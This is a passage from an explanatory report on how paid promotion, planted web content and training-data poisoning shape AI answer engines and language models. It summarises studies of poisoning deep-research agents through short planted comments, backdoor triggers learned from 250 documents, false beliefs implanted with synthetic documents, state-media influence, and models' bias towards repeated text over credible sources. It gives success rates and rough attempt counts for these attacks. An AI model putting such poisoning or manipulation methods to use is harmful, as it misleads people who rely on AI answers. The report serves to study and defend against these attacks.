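Clients that published more articles were not named more often, either in the set of 14 or in a separate test with 40 other clients. This counts somewhat against the vendors' promises, though the first few articles might account for most of the effect. The product category seemed to matter more. The engines named the client in at least 79% of answers in five categories, including exam preparation, and in at most 17% in four others, including cat food. With only 14 questions, even the gap between 52% and 68% could be due to chance.

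To test whether buying placements changes AI answers, researchers could recruit companies that want to buy them, randomly choose half to start immediately, and compare the answers about the two groups a month later.

Some individual cases in the study suggest that promotional pages reached AI answers. Network accounts promoted a client, a bicycle brand, as the king in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of its three answers, and Gemini repeated it while citing one of the network's articles. Google's AI Overview named a different brand as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. When the researchers asked which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one vendor that advertised through the network.

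### Deep-research agents and text that anyone can add

A deep-research agent is an AI system that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) used 176 questions on 11 topics to examine how much five of these agents rely on sites where anyone can post, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research, 0.4% (3 out of 748) of those from OpenAI's agent, and 17–19% of those from the three open-source agents.

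The same pages also appeared repeatedly. One open-source agent retrieved a single YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products, so a comment on a frequently retrieved page could reach people who phrase their questions differently.

To test this without misleading anyone, the researchers altered the search results sent to the open-source agents instead of editing live web pages. They took the user-generated page that each agent retrieved most often on a topic and added about 13 words recommending something fictional. The agents retrieved the altered page in 57–76% of runs, and the final report named the fictional item in 22–37% of all runs.

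Some topics were harder to manipulate. When agents received text recommending an invented cryptocurrency, they named it in at most 30% of their reports, compared with at least 45% for an invented roadside-assistance service. In a separate test of 460 questions about health supplements, one agent mentioned a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports.

All three open-source agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so current commercial agents may be harder to fool. The researchers did not run the attack on Gemini or OpenAI's agent, because that would have meant posting false claims on real websites. The citation figures suggest that a planted comment would have far more chances to influence Gemini than OpenAI's agent, although an agent can also use a page without citing it.

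### Whether newer engines cite fewer listicles

Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* reports that ChatGPT's citations of listicles fell by 30%, from 160,000 in December 2025 to 111,000 in January 2026. Seer is a marketing agency that helps clients adapt to such shifts. ChatGPT was citing fewer pages of every kind, so listicles' share of its citations fell less, from 17.2% to 15.5%. That share had been 17.8% in November, and it rose to 16.7% in the first part of February. On the same questions, listicles' share of citations in Google's AI Overviews stayed flat or rose.

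Seer counted any web address containing "best" or "top", so its figures combine independent reviews with self-promotion. Wells looked only at self-promotional lists over roughly the same winter and found no lasting decline. Ray found plenty of these lists in Google's citations from April to June 2026. In the *GEOHunter* tests that October, 49% of the cited pages with no apparent link to the network or its clients had listicle titles.

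These studies used different questions and definitions, and none compared an old and a new version of an engine on the same questions. The newest models may be more selective, but there is no good evidence so far of a sustained fall in listicle citations.

Publishers are also changing their titles. In the Chinese network, titles that promised a ranking fell from 50% of Bilibili placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles built around a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. Someone who tracks paid promotion by searching for "best" or "top" could therefore see a decline even if engines still cited as much of it.

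## Estimating whether a corpus enters training and changes a model

Researchers can count the promotional pages that an answer engine cites, but a model answering from its training usually cites nothing. To estimate a text's effect through training, researchers need three probabilities: that a crawl or a developer collects the text, that the text passes filtering, and that it changes the model's output. The product of the first two is the inclusion probability, the chance that a text placed on the web ends up in a finished training set. Estimating the third requires separate experiments, because a model can train on a text without any visible change in its output.

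### Web comments as a worked example

Graf and colleagues used a method they call HalfLife to estimate how likely comments that strangers post under articles and blog posts are to be included in training data. To avoid spamming real websites, they took saved pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and replaced the existing comments with planted ones, which averaged 37.5 words.

Of 181,857 pages they scanned, 3.4% had comments. They then ran the planted pages through the same steps that produced Dolma 3, the training data for Olmo 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of those pages, 28.8% passed the rules on length, repetition and similar features, 40.4% of the remainder passed the English check, and 47.1% of what was left passed the quality classifier. Together the filters kept 5.5%. The inclusion probability is therefore:

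0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, getting 250 planted comments into the finished data would take about 190,000 attempts (250 ÷ 0.0013). Each attempt is on a page picked at random from the crawl, and about 97% of those pages have no comments.

The real number of attempts is probably higher. A page with comments may not accept them from strangers, and saved pages don't show a site's spam defences. In a related count by the same team, only 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. If those were the only usable pages, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03% and the number of attempts would rise above 800,000. Commercial developers may also crawl and filter differently from the Olmo team.

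Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived filtering, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. The filters score whole pages, so a short comment probably has little effect on the score.

The team found no text advertisements in more than a million display advertising slots in the saved pages, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. They did not count sponsored articles, which a crawler can collect because they are ordinary page text.

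Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on 300 documents containing planted claims that one company was better than another, and 65.3% of the claims survived. Strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents. Rewriting therefore removes strange-looking text much more reliably than fluent promotional claims.

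### What planted preferences did to small models

To measure the third chance, the team trained five models from scratch, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The planted text favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. It made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words).

The team tested each model on pairs of sentences that were identical except that the two company names were swapped, and recorded which version the model assigned the higher probability. A score of 50% means no preference, and models trained without planted text scored between 52% and 55%. The team then put every model through instruction tuning, which is further training on example conversations that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This stage contained no planted text.

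The table shows how many percentage points each model moved towards the favoured company, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | 0.001% planted, before tuning | 0.001% planted, after tuning | 0.1% planted, before tuning | 0.1% planted, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
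| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift after instruction tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The planted text in these tests was formatted as a conversation, with user and assistant labels. Without those labels, which most marketing copy lacks, the effect on the largest model disappeared after tuning (−0.3 points). With only 20 test questions per pair of companies, differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

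This is mildly reassuring about larger models, but 1.3 billion parameters is tiny by commercial standards and the trend might not continue. The test also measures only how much a model leans towards one of two sentences, and a model that leans slightly towards Boeing can still give a balanced answer when someone asks about aircraft.

The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest rate, 0.001%, meant 520,000 planted tokens, or roughly 10,000 short passages. The amount of planted text seems to matter more than its share of the training data. The 65-million-parameter model moved 9.5 points after about 260,000 planted tokens, and the 709-million-parameter model moved 11.1 points after about 280,000, although it trained on eleven times as much other text.

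### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this directly on a different task in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. They wanted the model to produce nonsense when the phrase appeared in its input and to behave normally otherwise.

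The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. At least within this range, an attacker doesn't need more documents when the developer trains on more data.

The trigger-phrase result doesn't show that 250 articles can make a model recommend a payroll tool. The phrase had no other meaning for the model to unlearn, and the model only had to learn one crude response. The training data already contains many answers, in many wordings, to the question of which payroll tool is best, and a planted claim has to compete with all of them.

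The documents also averaged 1,680 tokens, while a planted comment in the HalfLife analysis has perhaps 50, so 250 comments would contain about 3% as much text as 250 of those documents. Getting 250 comments into the data would take an estimated 190,000 attempts, and nobody has shown that those comments would change an opinion.

Souly and colleagues also trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they continued training on clean text, the behavior gradually weakened. A promotional claim that entered early in training might fade too, unless other documents repeated it.

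A newly coined term resembles the trigger more than a brand comparison does. If only the psychologist's documents define "handover fog", a few hundred of them might be enough for a model to learn the definition. This is an inference from the gibberish test, which did not involve definitions.

### How many times a model must meet a fact

There is no fixed number of repetitions at which a model learns a fact, so *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures recall as a function of how often the fact appeared in training. Recall also depends on how varied the wording is. In an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, adding paraphrases raised a model's recall of invented biographies from 9.7% to 96.6%. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites the same work as showing that five variations were enough, but uses 200–300 short documents for each invented entity to imitate how facts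 appear on the web.

More complicated knowledge is harder to teach a model. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, took 36 research papers, court opinions and medical case reports too recent for the OLMo-2 models to have seen. They continued training the models on either repeated copies of each document or the same number of tokens of new explanations of it, such as a blog post, a textbook chapter, and questions and answers.

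In the test closest to real pretraining, a 7-billion-parameter model initially scored 34.3% on multiple-choice questions about stated facts. Repeated copies raised this to 37.2%, and explanations alone raised it to 42.3%. On questions that required combining facts, its score rose from 41.3% to 42.1% with copies and to 50.9% with explanations. The advantage of explanations grew with model size, and the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, gained little from them.

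Repeating a single sentence also produces shallower knowledge. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained this way often gave answers that were only roughly right. They scored 26–28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict. The gap was 3–4 points for models trained on varied examples.

These results suggest that the simplest kind of seeding, posting the same definition on many hosts, works poorly. Deduplication removes most of the copies, and a model learns less from the rest than it would from varied explanations. A term that other people adopt acquires varied explanations as they apply it, criticise it and answer questions about it. But a publisher can imitate this variety without any real discussion, because models can also learn from generated explanations like those Lee and colleagues produced with a language model.

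### Implanting false beliefs

Some safety researchers deliberately teach models false facts, partly to find out how far developers can control a model's beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and academic papers as if a false claim were true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a finished assistant, on these documents (that is, they gave it extra training on this smaller, chosen set of text). They did this for 24 claims, including that professionals bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

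The false beliefs typically emerged with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The model also tended to use the false temperature when the researchers asked it for smart-oven software or a bakery's maintenance budget. It usually maintained the false claim when a second model pointed out contradictions over four turns.

Plausibility mattered a lot. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity, took more documents to instill and were more likely to fail under questioning. The supplement seller's invented trial contradicts nothing a model has learned about how trials work, so it would probably take fewer documents and hold up better.

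Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to name famous institutions, invented institutions or none, and found no difference in belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language did reduce belief on some tests, although this altered more of the text than changing the institutions did. A prestigious affiliation may therefore add little to an invented paper used for training. This result doesn't show whether an affiliation helps when an answer engine retrieves the paper.

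These numbers don't transfer directly to the open web. In the main runs, half of the fine-tuning documents supported the false claim, and all the fine-tuning took place in one short burst after the rest of the model's training. A publisher's documents would be scattered among billions of others. Lee and colleagues cite work by Chang and colleagues in which each exposure to an invented fact slightly improved the model's knowledge of it, but some of that gain then faded.

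Trained beliefs seem harder to argue away than claims read in a prompt. When Slocum and colleagues only instructed models to accept a claim, the models often abandoned it in debate. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found a similar weakness even after special training to make prompted facts more convincing. The comparison models, trained on 10,000 documents per fact, resisted better. A false claim that reaches an answer through retrieval may therefore be easier to correct within the conversation than one learned in training.

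### State media, the largest natural case

Governments can publish far more than marketing departments can, usually without a paywall. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. They compared its Chinese documents with about 730,000 articles that the state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of the documents (1.64%) shared long stretches of wording with those articles, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular leaders or political institutions, the share reached 24%.

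Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Because the wording had spread to other sites, blocking the official ones would miss most of it. The same would presumably apply to a network of paid articles that other sites copy.

To test whether state-scripted articles change a model, the researchers gave the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model additional pretraining on them, then ordinary post-training in English. After 6,400 articles, its answers to Chinese questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Ordinary Chinese web text moved the answers in the same direction but less, so the effect of the state-scripted articles did not come only from training on more Chinese.

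This effect survived later training better than the company preferences in Graf and colleagues' work. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. The articles were longer, they came just before post-training, and the post-training was in a different language from the questions.

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model with state media removed from the training data, so the evidence for these models is indirect. When researchers gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive state media phrases, the models completed 3–10% of them, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the web. Human judges compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions and found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time.

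Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country, models were more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free. Good Authority, a political science publication, shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. This is a correlation, and countries with less press freedom also differ in other ways. But together with the training experiment, it is good evidence that published text changes commercial models through training.

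The influence can be benign. Waight and colleagues also examined vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries and found signs that public health agencies influence models' answers in a similar way. They expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other text and is used mainly in one country.

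The third condition makes a large difference. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open web datasets for training. State outlets supplied 0.2–0.6% of English pages in each crawl, but 17.8% of all Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen and 7.8% of Belarusian. These figures include independent public broadcasters as well as propaganda outlets. In Uyghur, government-controlled outlets supplied about 59% of the state-media pages, or roughly a tenth of all pages in the language.

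Such counts by website can be too low. Li and colleagues put state media at 0.2% of Chinese pages, while Waight and colleagues found 1.64% by comparing wording in a different dataset.

A publisher's share of crawled text also depends on whether other publishers block crawlers. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last part of this rise mainly to independent outlets blocking crawlers, which cut those outlets' pages several-fold. These figures use 2025 labels for every year, but 2022 labels give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. Promotional publishers want crawlers to visit, so they have the same advantage over newspapers that opt out.

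Some governments may already be planting text for models to train on. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the pro-Russian Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood training data. But a model can repeat such an article without having trained on it. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers on topics with little mainstream coverage. GDI attributes this to live search. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false narratives from China, Iran and Russia more generally.

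### A dataset uploaded to Hugging Face

Suppose the psychologist uploads the 500 question-and-answer pairs about "handover fog" to Hugging Face. A developer might download the dataset, or a general web crawl might reach its page.

Among the best-documented open corpora, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in FineWeb and DCLM. A crawler may save the description page but not the data files behind it, so the psychologist would do better to publish the pairs as ordinary web pages too.

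The tabiji upload relied on a general claim that commercial developers train on whatever people upload to Hugging Face. Outsiders can't check this claim because these developers don't publish the full composition of their training data. Developers do use some datasets from Hugging Face, which hosts FineWeb. But FineWeb is a specialist product with more than 15 trillion tokens of English text, so its popularity is weak evidence that developers will train on an unsolicited file.

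The chances multiply. In an invented example, if a developer has a 5% chance of collecting the dataset, the pairs have a 40% chance of surviving the filters, and training on them has a 25% chance of changing the model's answers, the overall chance is 0.5%. The chance of collection is the hardest to estimate.

Scattered comments each have their own small chance of inclusion, so someone who posts enough of them can expect a few to be included. With a dataset, a developer gets either all 500 pairs or none, depending on whether they download it. Adding another thousand rows wouldn't make anyone more likely to download it.

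If the pairs do enter training, their content is fairly well suited to changing a model, because they cover one new term in many wordings, with no competing definition. The tabiji records are much less concentrated, since most facts about a city or country appear only a few times. A model might learn the site's name from the web address in each travel advisory, but not much about what the site offers.

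### Why the uploader cannot readily measure success

If the corpus is open, the psychologist can at least search it for the text. Infini-gram, a search tool that covers trillions of words of public training data, finds exact sequences of words, so it would miss a pair that a developer had paraphrased. *BenchMarker* (2026), which checks whether test questions have leaked into training data, found exact matching in Infini-gram significantly less accurate than its own web-search method. That method assumes that anything online is probably in some model's training data, so it can't show whether a particular upload got in.

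Outsiders cannot search the training data of closed models. *Gaperon* (2025) acknowledges that, even for a widely known collection of books, its developers could not tell whether closed-data models had trained on it.

The remaining option is to question the model with web search switched off. A correct definition of "handover fog" would be some evidence that the model trained on the corpus, although it could guess much of the meaning from the words. Reproducing an invented detail that it could not have guessed would be stronger evidence. Failure would be very little evidence that the corpus was left out, because commercial models completed at most a tenth of the state-media phrases even though that wording appears in millions of documents.

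Success would not show that the upload was the cause either. The model might have learned the term from the psychologist's website, a preprint or a conference talk. A newer model also differs from the older one in size, other data and later training, so an improvement between versions may have nothing to do with the dataset.

A fairer test would start before publication, with the psychologist writing 100 small, unguessable details about the fictional workplaces used as examples in the glossary. The psychologist could choose 50 at random to publish and keep the others private. If a later model reproduced clearly more of the published details than of the private ones, publication would be the likely reason. To attribute the difference to Hugging Face in particular, the psychologist would have to publish those 50 details nowhere else, then wait for a model whose training data was collected after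 the upload.

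## How language models weigh sources by default

When an answer engine retrieves pages that contradict each other, the model usually answers anyway, and the names attached to the pages can affect which claim it repeats. Researchers who study this borrow their concepts from work on how people judge sources.

### How people judge sources

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students identical articles credited to different sources. For example, they credited an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students considered trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% considered trustworthy. Across four topics, a net 23.0% of opinions moved towards the article when students trusted the source, compared with 6.6% when they distrusted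 it. Students learned the facts about equally well in both cases.

Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, partly because agreement with the distrusted sources had risen. This delayed rise, called the "sleeper effect", has been hard to reproduce. *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* (Gillig and Greenwald, 1974) reports seven replications with 656 people that didn't find it. The encyclopedia entry *Sleeper Effects* cites a 2004 review that found it under certain conditions, such as when people think deeply about the message as they read it.

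In 1999, B. J. Fogg and Hsiang Tseng proposed several types of credibility, which the companion article *Credibility and Computing Technology* also describes. Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions, such as that friends tell the truth and car salespeople may not. Reputed credibility comes from third parties, through prizes, titles and links from other websites, for example. The article also distinguishes believing a source that isn't credible (a gullibility error) from rejecting one that would have been useful (an incredulity error). An answer engine makes a gullibility error if it repeats the supplement seller's invented trial, and an incredulity error if it ignores the bakery's own opening hours because the bakery is a business.

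People also tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) describes the original 1977 experiment, in which students rated 60 statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Students rated the statements that appeared in every session as more valid than the others, whether or not they were true. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

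### Measuring a model's source preference

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download) with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities, and changed one detail at a time to create 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. In one pair, a table from the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986, while another table gives 14 August 1987. The model must choose between the two dates, and because Sarah Kim is fictional, it can't rely on anything it learned about her in training.

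The sources are fictional too. They are government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users. The researchers measure how much the model's answer shifts when they add the sources:

source preference = P(A) with sources − P(A) without sources

Here P(A) is the probability the model gives to answer A, divided by the total for A and B. Suppose a model without source labels gives 44% to A, 36% to B and the rest to other words. P(A) is then 44 ÷ 80, or 55%. The researchers then label table A as coming from a government agency and table B from a social media user. If the probabilities change to 56% and 24%, P(A) becomes 56 ÷ 80, or 70%, so the source preference is 15 percentage points in the agency's favour.

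The subtraction removes any existing tendency to choose A, perhaps because one date looked more likely to the model. The researchers show the tables in both orders, because many models favour a particular position, and average the result over all the pairs. "Preference" here means a shift in probability and doesn't imply that the model has opinions about newspapers.

### Which sources the models favour

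All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government first and newspapers second, with individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the models ranked both institutional sources above both individual ones.

Every model also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. When the researchers labelled the circulation figure as an article ID, the preference disappeared, so the models weren't simply responding to big numbers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

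In another version, the models could also choose "Can't be answered", a sensible choice since neither table gave any reason to doubt the other. But most models chose it less than half the time. Eleven of the 13 ranked the four kinds of source in the same order as before.

None of the fictional newspapers had a record of accurate reporting. The models were given only a newspaper's name, such as "Hearthview District Daily Sun", and sometimes an unverified circulation figure. A promotional publisher can supply both, and many accounts in the *GEOHunter* network already use such names.

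### Repetition can reverse the ranking

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against social media users who gave a different answer, and varied how that answer appeared. The results table shows how much each arrangement changed the average source preference from the baseline of one government table against one social media table.

| Social media side | Average change (points) | Side the models favoured |
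|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 | Social media |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 | Social media |
| Two users, named together above a single table | 6.2 | Government |

Showing the table twice reversed the original preference in every model, even when both copies came from the same user. Adding a second user's name without a second copy had much less effect. The models' apparent deference to a majority was therefore mostly a response to repeated text. This is a poor way to weigh evidence, because repeating a claim usually adds nothing, whereas a second person might have checked it independently.

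Repeating an unsourced table often led models to prefer it over a sourced one. Repetition had a stronger effect when neither table had a source, which suggests that source names still weaken the effect somewhat.

The researchers also told the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model consistently returned to its original ranking.

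The result matters most for retrieval. Deduplication removes most exact copies from a training set like the one for Olmo 3, but an answer engine that passes three copies of a press release to a model gives it much the same kind of input as in this experiment. Repetition may also make a page more likely to be retrieved. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that search models that compare meanings score a passage higher when it mentions the query's subject more often. That finding concerns repetition of a name within one page, though, and the same models penalised longer documents.

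### Whether repetition makes a claim seem truer to a model

Schuster and colleagues compare their result to the illusory truth effect, but they measured whether models chose a repeated answer, not whether models rated it as true. Bouleimen and colleagues tested truth ratings. They had four models act as social media users reading five feeds of posts, with one statement appearing in every feed. Each model then rated the truth of that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7.

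Repetition raised Gemma-3-4B's truth ratings by 0.98 points, more than it raised the model's ratings of importance, interest or sentiment. Qwen2.5-7B's truth ratings rose by 1.01 points, but its importance ratings rose even more. This pattern looks like a general response to familiarity. Llama-3.1-8B's truth ratings rose by only 0.10 points, and GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model, showed no significant change.

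The Gemma, Qwen and Llama models were also among the 13 that favoured the repeated table. Llama's results are the most informative because repetition could reverse its choice between two answers but barely changed how true it rated a statement. The size of the effect therefore depends on the task as well as the model, so answer engines may not all respond to repetition in the same way.

### Training a model to disregard copies

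Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models. They kept one copy unchanged as a "teacher" and trained another, the "student", on 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and individuals. They gave the student each conflict both with and without a repeated table, and trained it in both cases to match the probabilities that the teacher produced without the repetition. The repeated version counted for 80% of the training objective and the ordinary version for 20%, which helped to preserve the original source preferences.

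The researchers tested the student model on government and social media sources, which had not appeared in its training, and added an instruction to consider credibility. When the choice was between a government table and an unsourced one, repetition originally changed the source preference by 45.9 points and afterwards by 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%. Without repetition, the preference for the government table fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so the student kept about 72.5% of it.

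The need for training is clearer when government sources are compared with social media. Before training, Gemma favoured government sources by only 3.4 points, while repetition changed the result by 33.2 points. After training, the preference was 9.1 points and the effect of repetition was 7.2 points.

This is good evidence that the bias is avoidable in language models. But the researchers trained only one small model, and all the copies were exact, so the result may not extend to paraphrases. A model that learned to ignore agreement altogether would also lose useful evidence, because some sources that agree are independent.

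### Relevance and style without a named source

In an earlier study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) removed the source names and looked at the text itself. They collected real web passages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They then gave a model one passage that supported "yes" and another that supported "no", and recorded its answer. A passage's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

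Adding scientific references to a passage or making its tone more objective had little effect on its win rate, or lowered it. Making the passage more obviously relevant raised it substantially, even when the edit only added an opening sentence saying that "the following text is about the question" and repeating the question. The baseline for these comparisons was passages with a harmless "Thanks for reading!" added at the end.

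This is compatible with the 2023 GEO experiment, in which adding citations and quotations made pages more visible. Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much of an answer cited a page, whereas Wan and colleagues measured whether the answer took the page's side. A model could write three sentences about the supplement seller's references and still conclude that the product doesn't work.

Wan and colleagues tested models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. They instructed the models to use only the supplied text, which didn't include web addresses or publication dates, so the experiment can't show that models ignore who wrote a text. It does suggest that when models aren't given the source, a promotional page may gain more from matching the question closely than from looking scholarly.

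### Real websites and newer commercial models

More recent tests use the names of real websites. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, as they searched the web for products, accommodation and research papers. The researchers compared items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the results. All 12 models favoured Walmart, ten favoured Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

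Another comparison used pairs of items in which one met an extra requirement. When the worse item came from a favoured website and the better one from a disfavoured website, the models chose the worse item 68% of the time. With the websites reversed, they chose it 2% of the time. Both figures are medians and count only the cases in which a model chose exactly one of the two items.

Some of the seemingly worse items might have been better in ways the list of requirements missed. To rule this out, Song and colleagues changed only the items' source labels. In all three domains, every model chose an item more often when it carried a favoured name. Hiding the names weakened the preferences.

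Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models articles and products with essentially the same content under different real names. Some preferences were sensible, such as choosing the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for medical papers but 19% for computer vision papers. Others were harder to justify, such as some models' preference for news sources with fewer followers. The models in *Whose Facts Win?*, by contrast, all favoured popular accounts.

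Khan and colleagues also warn about impersonation, because models handle different forms of the same name inconsistently. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when the source was identified by its full name, but only 53% when it was identified by its X handle. Publishers could exploit this inconsistency by inventing a handle or address that resembles a trusted one.

Song and colleagues found that telling models to disregard the source largely failed. Supplying missing details about an item worked better, as did a prompt that countered assumptions about its source. This suggests that models sometimes use a website's name in place of information they lack.

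Some search systems also give source authority more weight than others do. *SourceBench* (2026) found that GPT-5 tended to choose more authoritative sources among pages with similar content, whereas Gensee's "Deep Search" mode found relevant pages but overlooked authority. These studies confirm that source names matter in newer commercial systems. They didn't test whether repetition can override a source's name, so the evidence for that still comes mainly from the 13 open-weight models.

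### Why a model's ratings can differ from its answers

Asking a model which of two sources is more credible does not always show which one it will favour when they conflict. Schuster and colleagues compared models' answers to this question with their choices between conflicting tables, across 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 139, the direct question produced a significantly stronger preference for the same source. In 38, the model significantly favoured one source when asked and the other when choosing between tables. For instance, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B rated older people as more credible but favoured facts from younger people.

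Wan and colleagues found a similar gap for text. Models' ratings of how convincing a passage was, on a scale from 1 to 5, had little relation to how often the passage won. Khan and colleagues report that GPT-4.1-Mini appeared to favour accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to larger followings when choosing between articles.

A likely reason is that the model has different information in the two tasks. A question about credibility contains little except the sources' names, so the reply can follow what people commonly write about newspapers or social media. In a factual question, the wording, order and repetition of the evidence can also affect the answer. A model can therefore describe a sensible policy on sources without following it, so a developer needs to test its answers to factual questions.

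### What invented sources leave unsettled

*Whose Facts Win?* uses fictional source names, which allow a clean test of general assumptions about newspapers or governments but leave out most of what matters about a promotional page. None of its four source types is a company, so the ranking doesn't show whether a model would place the payroll company's blog near the newspapers, near the social media users or somewhere else.

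The sources in the invented-source test also had no stake in the answer. A registry gains nothing by changing Sarah Kim's date of birth, but the payroll company gains customers if people believe its listicle. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research showing that people find scientific findings less credible once they learn that the funding was private. The test has no equivalent of a funding statement or an advertising label, so it can't show whether models make a similar adjustment.

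The two answers were designed to be equally plausible, whereas real promotional claims range from ordinary prices to miracle cures. All the material was in English, and the models had to choose an answer without first reasoning step by step or searching for more evidence. A current answer engine that can do both might detect that two pages share a publisher, or it might collect more copies of the same claim.

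Every test question came with two conflicting answers, but no other source contradicted the BBC's hot dog ranking. A model could therefore rank governments, newspapers and personal websites perfectly by reliability and still repeat the false claim, unless it also treated a single personal website as too little evidence for an answer.

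## Weighing a claim made by an interested source

An interested source gains if people believe its claim, but it may still be right, and for some claims it is the best source available. A reader can decide how much to believe the claim by taking five steps in order: state the claim exactly, ask whether the source is in a position to know, ask whether it would say the same if the claim were false, count the independent sources, and look for a test that the source could have failed. The early steps take seconds and are sometimes enough to decide.

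### State the exact claim

Promotional pages often combine several claims in one sentence. Suppose the payroll company writes: "Our CleanRun rate, the share of payslips that need no correction, was 99.2% last year, which makes us the most accurate tool for small firms." The sentence defines a term, reports a figure about the company and compares the company with its rivals.

The company is the best authority on what it means by "CleanRun rate", so its definition needs no outside confirmation. Its word is ordinary evidence for the 99.2% figure, because it has the records and an auditor or an unhappy client could expose a false number. Its claim to have the most accurate tool is weak evidence, because the company is judging its own merit. The same goes for people who publish frameworks, such as the psychologist who coined "handover fog".

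Some claims are too vague to be false. "Trusted by industry leaders" could mean two customers or two thousand, so a reader should either replace it with a claim specific enough to be wrong or ignore it.

### Ask whether the source can know

The payroll company sees its own corrections but not its rivals', so it can't know how it compares unless somebody runs the same payroll through several products. If it lists a competitor's prices, it probably took them from the competitor's website, so that website is the source to check.

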